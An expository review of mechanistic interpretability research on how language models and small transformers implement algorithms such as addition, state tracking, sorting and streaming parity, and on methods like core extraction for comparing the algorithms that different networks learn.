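The networks in the clock and pizza studies learned only modular addition. A language model learns to add while learning to predict text, and ordinary sums do not wrap around, so there is no obvious reason for it to use circles. Two studies of how language models add reach conclusions that seem incompatible. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules with no single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, conclude that the models use the clock algorithm.

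Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (Llama 3 in the earlier study, Llama 3.1 in the later one). Nikankin and colleagues also included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All these models treat every number up to at least 360 as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer at once and can't work digit by digit as people do on paper.

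### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts for the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and kept only the ones the model answered correctly. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position.

Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by that number. Researchers can convert the vector into token scores to see which answers the neuron favours. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Most of them fitted at least one of these kinds of rule:

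| Kind of rule | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A few rules together can pick out a single answer, even though each rule alone leaves many possible. Suppose one neuron makes the answers 90 to 99 more likely when the sum is in that range, and another makes all answers ending in 5 more likely when the sum ends in 5. For 36 + 59, both neurons are active, and 95 is the only answer that both make more likely. Neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers often provide information to later layers instead of making particular answers more likely.

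To label a neuron, the researchers compared the list of prompts that satisfy a rule with an equally long list of the prompts to which the neuron contributes most. If the lists overlapped by at least 60 percent, the neuron got the label. They labelled 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. The standard is fairly lenient, because a neuron can miss up to 40 percent of the prompts that its rule covers, and the researchers chose the rules themselves after looking at activation patterns.

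The causal evidence is stronger. Accuracy was 95 percent before any neurons were removed. Switching off all neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on other prompts. In another experiment, the researchers checked which rules each prompt satisfied and removed neurons for those rules. This hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

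The model had more matching neurons on average for prompts it got wrong than for prompts it got right, although the researchers had expected errors to occur when too few rules applied. On the prompts it got wrong, these neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less in total, so the problem seems to be unreliable rules rather than missing ones.

The rules developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, when it could first do arithmetic well, to step 143,000. On average, neurons that were also in the final set accounted for 79 percent of the rules' total effect at each checkpoint. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced, but they did not examine the first 23,000 steps.

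### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with the numbers themselves. They recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the activations repeat at each interval. The strongest short periods were 2, 5 and 10. The activations for two-digit numbers also changed steadily as the number grew. A single formula combines the two patterns:

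helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine functions of the number a. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to the activations, turns them into a vector in the residual stream. With only one period, the formula would describe a helix, which circles while moving steadily in one direction. With four periods, each number has a place on four circles and one line. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the line and the circle with the longest period give the approximate size. The researchers included period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

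They tested the formula on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of these right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent. Using activation patching, they inserted the fitted helix for *a* into a run with a different first number and measured how much the score of *a* + *b* rose. In GPT-J, at the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, which is 86 percent of the 8.34 rise from the real activations. A standard compression of the activations to nine dimensions raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial with equally many terms raised it by 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, and had no effect when they fitted it to the numbers in scrambled order.

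They then traced the calculation through GPT-J:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account on individual neurons, using the most important 1 percent, which were enough for GPT-J to solve 80 percent of the problems. They described each neuron's input as a sum of straight lines and cosine waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted values, the neurons achieved about 75 percent of their normal performance, which leaves about a quarter unexplained.

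The evidence for step 3 has a larger gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks multiply sines and cosines, as the clock algorithm requires, but they could not find this computation in the network. The clock and pizza algorithms differ in this step, so the experiments support addition on circles but do not show that the models use the clock algorithm. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama 3.1 less well than the other two models, although Llama is by far the best of the three at adding. The researchers think Llama may use additional methods.

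The circles may explain GPT-J's mistakes. More than 70 percent of its wrong numerical answers are too low or too high by exactly 10. The conversion into scores is a more likely cause than carrying errors. The final scores tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so if the answer is 95, 85 and 105 also get high scores. Carrying errors would make answers that are 10 too low more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but there was no significant increase in those cases.

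### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Later authors disagree about whether the two accounts conflict. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views, whereas the philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both as evidence that language models represent numbers on several circles. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

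For a single neuron, describing the activation as a wave and describing it as a rule can be equivalent. Suppose a neuron's activation is cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. It is 1 when s ends in 5, 0.81 when s ends in 4 or 6, and negative when s ends in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2. We could call this a wave with period 10 or a rule for sums ending in 5. Similarly, cos(2π(s − 95)/100) is above 0.9 for sums from 88 to 102, so a wave with a long period can approximate a rule for sums in a range.

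Many of the rules do repeat in this way. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for addition neurons that Llama 3 8B uses across plain sums, Python code and word problems. On plain sums, these neurons received 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for remainders of the result and 387 for ranges of the result (one neuron can have several labels). A pattern in the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, and a pattern in the last two digits repeats every 100. But the possible remainder rules also include division by 3, 7 and 13, which do not match any period in the helix.

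Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every format but does not always activate it correctly. The shared neurons clearly control the answer, but they are in the layers that produce it, so copying their activations might correct the output even if the original failure began in an earlier layer.

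In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct link between the two accounts. They used distributed alignment search to find the subspace where Llama 3.1 8B represents a sum, then looked for neurons that write to it. They found 28 in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP block. These neurons fall into separate groups, whose activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output vector lies in the plane of the circle with the same period. Within a group, the scaled output vectors add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that circle.

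Switching off these 28 neurons lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers instead switched off all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was still 86 percent. This check is important because such searches can find variables that a model does not use, as apparently happened with the carry variable in the same model.

The short periods make the answer more precise. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers. Most of the 9-point loss when only the 28 neurons remained came from sums of two large numbers, probably because the search missed some neurons with long periods.

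So a neuron that looks like an isolated rule can belong to a group that computes part of the sum. "Bag of heuristics" fairly describes the individual neurons but leaves out this organization. Evaluating the rules, adding up the scores, and choosing the highest is also an algorithm in the broad sense of a sequence of steps. Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" more strictly, for a general procedure that works in every case, and the models' mistakes show that they do not have a perfect one. The groups in layer 18 are evidence of a more general procedure than a list of unrelated rules, but only for addition in one model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model may also contain both heuristics and exact computation.

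The groups do not show whether Llama uses the clock algorithm. Each neuron in its gated MLP blocks multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, so the neurons could compute the products that the clock algorithm needs. For tasks with months, weekdays or hours, each reading carried one of the two inputs in about 17 of the 28 neurons. For ordinary addition, both readings of every neuron depended on both numbers, which makes it harder to tell what the multiplication does.

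### The same periods with different uses

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the periods GPT-J and Llama share are not a product of their transformer architecture. It reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model examined, including recurrent networks, which process text through a running memory. Older word embeddings such as GloVe, which represent each word by the words that appear near it, had the same peaks. So did a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

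A peak does not mean that a number's remainder is easy to read. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same text, then tried to predict each number's remainder from its embedding with a linear classifier. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they found:

| Model | Peak at period 10? | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
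|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | Yes, stronger than in the transformer | About 0 | About 0 |

They also prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder linearly. In a simple version of their construction, each number has one coordinate, equal to its last digit plus B times its number of tens. If B is 0, numbers with the same last digit have the same coordinate. If B is 1, then 19, 28 and 37 all have the coordinate 10, although their last digits differ. In both cases the average coordinate rises by 1 from each last digit to the next, so the peak at period 10 is equally strong, but when B is 1 the groups for different last digits overlap.

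The frequencies of numbers in text are enough to produce the peaks, but not to make the remainders readable. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the peaks but its remainders became unreadable. The LSTM's remainders became readable when the researchers added residual connections, a small architectural change that carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

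This is a good reason not to infer an algorithm from a Fourier transform alone. It is less of a problem for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who also changed the helix and observed the effect on the answer. But different algorithms can use the same kind of representation, even one that affects the answer. For example, clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles.

A model may also have a suitable representation and not use it for the calculation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 + 8 = 14 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, then converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months on a circle of 12, but it does not find the answer by moving halfway round. When the researchers copied the representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" into another question about months, the model tended to answer "February".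 Copying from the August question into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The circular representation of the answer became detectable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. The researchers did not work out how the model converts the sum into a month.

### Adding one digit at a time

Some newer models split numbers into single digits, so they have to add differently. Because they write the most significant digit first, they must anticipate carries from columns they have not yet written. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how one of these models, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers.

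They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 148 + 275 + 376, the tens digits add up to 18 and the units digits to 19. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.8 + 0.19 = 1.99, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 799. If the model slightly overestimates the potential, it will carry 2 and start the answer with 8.

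If this is right, mistakes should be most common when Φ is close to a whole number and least common when it is halfway between two. Wen and colleagues found this pattern. A curve calculated by assuming random errors in Φ with a standard deviation of about 0.05 explained 80 percent of the variation in the error rate.

They also trained probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the final layer, and used them to correct the model's digits. With both probes, 86.7 percent of digits were right. This rose to 96.0 percent when the procedure was given the true carry, but only to 90.5 percent with the true column sum. The carry is therefore the main weakness, unlike in GPT-J, where carrying did not explain the answers that were off by ten.

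In Qwen's final layer, the digits 0 and 9 are far apart, though they would be neighbours on a clock face. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why most mistakes are off by one and do not wrap round from 9 to 0. The gap between 0 and 9 is weak evidence against circular representations elsewhere in the network, because the final layer mainly reflects which digit the model is about to write. Wen and colleagues have not yet identified the components that estimate the carry.

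## When does training on one task produce different algorithms?

Clock and pizza networks both add correctly, so researchers can still argue that they run the same algorithm described at different levels of detail. This is harder to argue when two networks do equally well on inputs like those in training but make different mistakes on other inputs or respond differently to the same intervention. Several simple tasks produce such networks.

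### Two ways to track shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow a row of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give the order after each one. For example, suppose three objects start in the order ABC:

1. Swap the first two places. The order is now BAC.
2. Swap the last two places. The order is now BCA.
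3. Swap the first and last places. The order is now ACB.
4. Move the last object to the front. The order is now BAC.

A transformer that carried out one rearrangement per layer would need about 100 layers for the full task. The researchers found no sign of this method, and each model seemed to use one of two other methods.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements before it knows the order they apply to. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together swap the last two places. Applying these two combined steps to ABC gives BCA and then BAC, as before. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements that a position has combined:

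h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

Here h(t, l) is what the network holds at position t after layer l, which is the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements up to that position. The dot means "followed by". In the example, position 4 holds the combination of steps 3 and 4 after one layer, and of all four steps after two. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2^7 is 128.

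The parity-associative algorithm first finds whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Moving the last object to the front takes two swaps, so step 4 is even. The other three steps are odd, so the total is odd, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA as possible answers. A network can find the parity by counting the odd steps, without tracking their order.

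The network must still distinguish among the three remaining orders. In three-object models of this type, the activations for the six possible orders form a triangular prism, with the odd orders at one end and the even orders at the other. Each long edge joins one odd and one even order, though the pairs differ from model to model. For example, if the orders in each pair have the same last object and that object is C, the possible orders are ABC and BAC, and odd parity leaves only BAC. The network identifies the pair in a tree-like way, as in the associative algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas did not establish how it combines this partial information, and they suspect that the method is brittle and may involve memorization.

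### Telling the two apart

Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching to distinguish the algorithms. They took a clean and a corrupted sequence that differed only in the first step, and copied activations from the beginning of the clean sequence into the run on the corrupted one.

In the example, suppose the corrupted sequence begins by moving the last object to the front. Its correct final order is CAB, which is even. If the network has already computed the parity at the last position, copying the earlier activations can no longer change it. But the copied activations can still convey that C is last. Combining "C is last" with "even" gives ABC, which is wrong for both sequences. An associative network doesn't compute parity separately, so it should output either BAC or CAB.

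In models of the parity-associative type, copying activations in the middle layers did produce answers with the wrong parity. Other tests divided the models in the same way:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the parity? | Only in the last layer, if at all | Yes, from early layers |
| Highest score for a head that attends more to odd steps | 3% with three objects, 6% with five | 90% with three objects, 84% with five |
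| Progress during training | Parity and exact order improve together | Parity first, then exact order |
| Failure on longer sequences | Parity and exact order fail at the same length | Exact order fails first |

The last two tests need only the model's answers. On sequences slightly longer than it can handle, a parity-associative model gives the wrong order but still gets the parity right. With three objects, only two of the five wrong orders have the right parity, so its mistakes fall on those two. The associative models generally did better on longer sequences.

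Li, Guo and Andreas caution that these signs are necessary but not sufficient, since a network might show all of them while doing something more complicated. The evidence that the models form two distinct groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that either group runs exactly the algorithm described.

### What steers the choice

For some models, changing only the order of the training data changed the algorithm they learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, with or without pretraining on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm otherwise. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

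Earlier training on other tasks could change which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even the pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Initially untrained models always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents. These documents consisted of names of rearrangements, and each document's "topic" made some names more common than others. It isn't obvious why this training helps, since predicting the documents requires no tracking. Training on random documents first had no effect.

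Starting with short sequences had no clear effect on which algorithm the models learned, although the researchers had also expected it to favour the associative algorithm, because parity should be less useful there. Of five GPT-2 models, two learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one. All five handled 25 rearrangements perfectly, but only the associative models then coped with 50. A test with 25 rearrangements would therefore not have shown this difference.

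There is also a faster method for three objects. It tracks the parity and counts rotations modulo 3, which needs only a fixed number of layers, but the models did not appear to use it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes similar shortcuts for a wider class of problems and leaves open the question of when training favours them.

### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry and colleagues trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each, and no information about position. All received the same training data in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

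The models sorted lists of the training length almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted nearly every list and the others sorted almost none. They call the first group's solutions single-stage and the second group's two-stage.

When a model sorting 12, 4, 7, 3 has just written 4, it must next find 7, the smallest number above 4. In a single-stage model, the first attention layer attends to several larger numbers, such as 7 and 12. The model often gives the right answer even when this layer attends most to the wrong number, so later parts of the network probably choose among the candidates. There are about 3.6 candidates on average at the training length.

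In two-stage models, each attention layer has only about 1.5 candidates. The first layer usually handles cases where the next number is close to the current one, and the second handles larger gaps. When the gap was 1, most two-stage models still gave the right answer after the researchers removed the second attention layer.

To confirm this division, the researchers forced one layer's attention onto a number they chose and checked whether the model wrote that number. Forcing the second layer's attention worked almost every time. Forcing the first layer's attention only along the path that bypasses the second layer had less influence as the gap grew.

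For medium-sized gaps, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for its search. When the current number was 250, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's attention usually landed between 250 and the chosen number. It rose with the chosen number, then levelled off at around 300.

### Why longer lists expose the difference

When a model trained on lists of 16 sorts a longer one, the numbers are closer together. For K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

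(N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 for a list of 256. Single-stage models cannot reliably separate very close numbers, but these are too rare in short lists to affect the models' accuracy much. Two-stage models sorted the longer lists almost perfectly.

The explanation also predicts errors at the training length. Among models trained on lists of 32, two-stage models got every prediction right on lists of 32 consecutive numbers, while single-stage models got 89 percent right. Training would almost never include such a list, since its probability is about 1 in 10^39. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, sorted consecutive numbers perfectly.

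The relative size of the starting weights largely determined which solution emerged. With equal scales of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. With the second layer's scale raised to 0.013, all of them did, and with the first layer's raised to 0.012 instead, none did. Plausibly, the layer with larger weights develops useful structure first. A wider range of possible numbers also favoured the two-stage solution, while longer activation vectors favoured the single-stage one. This suggests that models learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for a single layer.

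Two further experiments limit what we can conclude from the number of stages. With two heads per layer, single-stage models and models with only one layer also handled longer lists, so a single stage of attention is not a weakness in itself. In a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and single-stage models did better on longer lists. The two-stage models performed poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which becomes more common as lists grow.

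"Repeatedly find the next larger number" describes both sorting solutions, so we could call them one algorithm at that level. But to predict which models will fail on consecutive numbers, we also need to know how each model finds the next number.

### Short programs from networks that generalize

Huang and colleagues rewrite trained transformers as programs in the RASP language, which provides another way to study these differences. They trained models on inputs with fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, they found models that handled the longer inputs and recovered a short program from each. They also found such models for 14 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) and recovered programs for nine.

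Networks of very different sizes could yield the same program. A one-layer model and a four-layer model both learned to find the most common symbol in a text. Their exact translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, but pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. On another task, copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, the method recovered two different programs, one that stores information about groups of three symbols and one that uses only attention operations.

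The sorting program first collects the numbers above the current one, giving most weight to the smallest. It then keeps the strongest candidate, or ends the list if no candidate is clearly strongest. This resembles the single-stage solution, with one attention step followed by a choice. The original transformer could still sort lists longer than those in training, which fits the finding that single-stage models do not always fail on longer lists.

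The method failed on models that could not handle longer inputs partly because the test requires a program to match the model's answers, including wrong ones, on inputs of up to 150 tokens. If a model sorts short lists with a simple algorithm but fails on longer ones, the program has to reproduce its errors. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, they could recover programs from some of these models. They still could not for others, so some of the models probably do use a more complicated algorithm even on short inputs.

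### Different seeds and different training data

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 250 transformers of each size to count from one number to another, and 200 of each size to add long numbers. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits.

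At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that succeeded on the longer problems and one that failed. Larger models were generally more likely to succeed at addition. Some minimum capacity was also necessary, since every one-layer counting model was nearly perfect at the training length but failed at length 60. The outcome can therefore depend on the seed, but the two groups don't necessarily run different algorithms, since a failing model might carry out the same steps less precisely.

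Another of their experiments provides better evidence because the models' mistakes follow a rule. The models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fit both of two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

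In one set of 80 six-layer models, most got every such sentence right, but some got every one wrong. Most of the three-layer models scored around 70 percent, so they did not follow either rule consistently. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on more statements with a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn example, more of the models learned the correct rule.

Sometimes a model learns the wrong rule because its training examples are too hard. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a transformer can tell which points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this exactly if the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L links, or nine for two layers. The exact method is equivalent to computing powers of the matrix of direct links, which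 show which points can be reached from each point in a given number of steps.

Training examples within this limit push the model towards the exact algorithm, while examples beyond it favour a cruder rule based on how many links each point has. Removing these harder examples led both simplified and ordinary transformers to learn the exact algorithm.

### How a memorized table can become an algorithm

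*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) tracks a single network as it changes from one solution to another. The network reads a string of zeros and ones and, after each symbol, outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd, a task called streaming parity. It is a recurrent network, with a vector of activations as its memory, and was trained on all strings of up to 10 symbols.

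The researchers treated each distinct vector as a state and recorded how each new symbol moved the network from one state to another. At first, the network had a separate state for every training string, and these states formed a tree that worked as a memorized table. There are 2,047 strings of up to 10 symbols, counting the empty one, and a table of them has no entries for strings of 11.

The states then began to merge. For example, "1" and "100" both contain an odd number of ones, so adding the same symbols to each always gives the same answer. The network can use one state for both without making mistakes. Once enough states had merged, every new symbol led back to an existing state, and the network could process strings of any length. Its error fell for all lengths at the same moment, and it was still accurate on strings of 10,000 symbols.

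Training had no direct incentive to produce an algorithm for long strings. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the fact that similar activations produce similar outputs. If one of two nearby states gives the right answer and the other does not, moving the second towards the first reduces its error. In their simplified model, two states can merge if they agree on all later answers and

C < N · G^(n−m)

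N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. C is a constant that depends on the network's design. G is the factor by which each step initially shrinks the distance between states, and it is below 1 when the starting weights are small. States for longer strings therefore merge more easily, and merging requires enough data and small enough starting weights. Experiments showed a sharp boundary between networks that kept their table and answered long strings at chance level and networks that solved them perfectly.

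All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every later answer, as the theory requires. But some states that could have merged did not, so the final network had more than the two states it needed. A standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced it to a two-state algorithm, with one state for odd and one for even. Two networks with different duplicates would still give the same answer to every string, and replacing a state with its duplicate would not affect any later answer, so the networks differ only in implementation. The memorized table is a different algorithm because it fails on the next longer string.

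The theory covers only interactions between pairs of nearby states, and it may not explain what happens in transformers. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe saw a similar merging in the attention patterns, but not in the hidden activations.

### A test for different algorithms

These cases suggest that two descriptions give substantively different algorithms if they predict different errors, results on new kinds of input, or responses to some intervention. This test compares the descriptions' predictions rather than the networks' behavior, because two networks can carry out the same algorithm and still behave differently if one does so less accurately.

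*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows why the choice of intervention matters. The study trained 270 transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could check that a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, or that every closing bracket has an earlier partner. The training strings passed both checks or neither, so they did not include strings like `())(()`, which passes only the first check because its third bracket has no partner.

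All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules give different answers, most models followed one rule or the other. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. For deeper models, the researchers could often predict which rule a model followed from its attention patterns on strings like those in training. Models that followed the nesting rule tended to have attention heads that distinguished positions with too many closing brackets from other positions.

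But the heads did not always help the model follow the rule. The researchers removed these patterns by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of head then applied the nesting rule less reliably to the new strings, while models with another type applied it more reliably, even though both types were equally good signs that a model followed the rule. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average.

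A component can therefore interfere with an algorithm that the rest of the network carries out. The intervention on the shuffled objects is more informative because the parity-associative description predicts a specific wrong answer.

Tests on new inputs can also mislead. Some one-layer models classified the new strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that should fail. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar inputs. If so, two networks could follow the same rule on every familiar string and still disagree on new ones.

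## Can networks be compared without first naming the algorithm?

Li, Guo and Andreas could sort their networks into two groups because they had already written down two algorithms for tracking shuffled objects. For most tasks, researchers have no such list. Two methods from 2026 therefore compare networks before anyone has described what either network does. Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) isolates a small set of activation directions that a task depends on, so researchers can look for an equivalent set in other networks. Congruity scores how hard it is to tell two networks apart by their activations. If these methods work, a researcher could find an algorithm in a small network and check whether it is likely to describe a large one.

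### How core extraction works

Schiffman borrows the idea of a core from engineering. In a linear system, a fixed matrix A turns each state into the next. Some parts of the state may never respond to the input, and others may never influence the output. An engineer can delete both without changing the system's behaviour, and the smallest system that remains is unique except for the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates can alter every entry of A but not its eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how much A shrinks, stretches or rotates a state at each step.

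No such theorem covers transformers, so ACE is an empirical substitute. It looks for directions that are both active, meaning they vary with the input, and relevant, meaning they affect the output:

1. Record a layer's activations on many inputs and subtract their average. This gives a matrix H with one row per input.
2. For each input, calculate how the output of interest responds to small changes in the activations. Stack these gradients in a matrix J.
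3. Compute HJᵀ, whose entries are large only where the activations vary along directions that matter for the output. A singular value decomposition, HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ, ranks the patterns in this matrix by size.
4. Take the r largest patterns, U_r. The core is the subspace spanned by HᵀU_r.
5. Run the network with only the core, then with everything except the core. The core is sufficient if the network can still do the task with it alone, and necessary if the network falls to chance without it.
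6. Fit a matrix to the way activations move within the core, and calculate its eigenvalues.

In the copying network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda used to illustrate the interpretability illusion, the hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x) and the gradient of the output is (0, 2, 1). ACE gives the direction (1, 0, 1) instead of the illusory (1, 1, 0). Removing ACE's direction sets the output to zero, and keeping only that direction leaves the output unchanged. But the core includes the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. As Schiffman acknowledges, a core can therefore pass both tests even if some parts of it don't matter.

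### Four symbols in a ring

Schiffman's three small transformers learned to predict a random process that moves around a ring of four symbols. At each step, the process stays where it is with probability 0.75 and moves to the next symbol with probability 0.25. All three networks predicted the next symbol correctly 74.8 percent of the time. Keeping only the three-dimensional core left their accuracy unchanged, while removing it reduced their accuracy to between 24 and 26 percent, about the 25 percent expected by chance.

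The nearly perpendicular cores overlapped by about 0.03, where 1 means the same subspace. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.05. The evidence that the cores match is that canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best-matching directions in two subspaces, gave correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96.

The two highest correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because in a larger set of 12 networks even random subspaces had correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. The third correlation clearly separated the cores from the rest. It was 0.95 for the cores, 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for untrained networks.

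Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts each core state from the previous one. Apart from the value 1, which every process of this kind has, the ring's eigenvalues are 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5. At each step, the complex pair rotates the state by about 18 degrees and shrinks it to 79 percent of its size. All three cores had the same pair, and their third eigenvalues were between 0.48 and 0.51.

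This match is weaker evidence about the networks' method than it may appear. The best prediction depends only on the current symbol, so a network only has to distinguish the four symbols. Any three-dimensional code that does this will move, on average, according to the ring's eigenvalues, because the data moves that way. Schiffman also suggests that shared cores may reflect the process that generated the data.

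### Rotations in modular addition

For addition modulo 53, Schiffman averaged the core activations over all inputs with the same answer, then fitted a matrix that maps each answer's average to the next answer's. After grokking, the matrix's main eigenvalues described rotations that return to the start after 53 steps, matching the circles of the clock algorithm. Each of the three networks used its own set of frequencies, so here the eigenvalues differed between runs. The networks shared only the general pattern that adding 1 is a rotation.

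The procedure can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because averaging over all input pairs (a, b) with the same answer removes the pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b.

A core's size also depends on how long training lasts. At epoch 2,000, about 10 directions were enough to do the task, and removing 18 destroyed the network's ability to do it. With continued weight decay, the core kept growing as the network spread the same computation over more frequencies. The core did not grow in copies of the networks that Schiffman trained without weight decay from epoch 900.

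Schiffman uses this redundancy to explain why grokking takes longer for small moduli. A larger modulus p offers more frequencies that can do the same job, and together they reach the strength needed for correct answers sooner. The predicted delay between memorizing the training examples and generalizing is

delay = −Ω ln(1 − p_crit / p)

Here Ω depends on the training settings and p_crit is a minimum modulus. For one-layer networks, the best fit was Ω = 2,767 steps and p_crit = 23.1, which gives a delay of about 3,800 steps for p = 31 and 720 for p = 101. The formula explained 99.8 percent of the variation in the measured delays. A larger modulus also means more training examples, but giving networks more examples at p = 31 changed the delay by at most about a third, far less than expected if the amount of data alone explained the delay.

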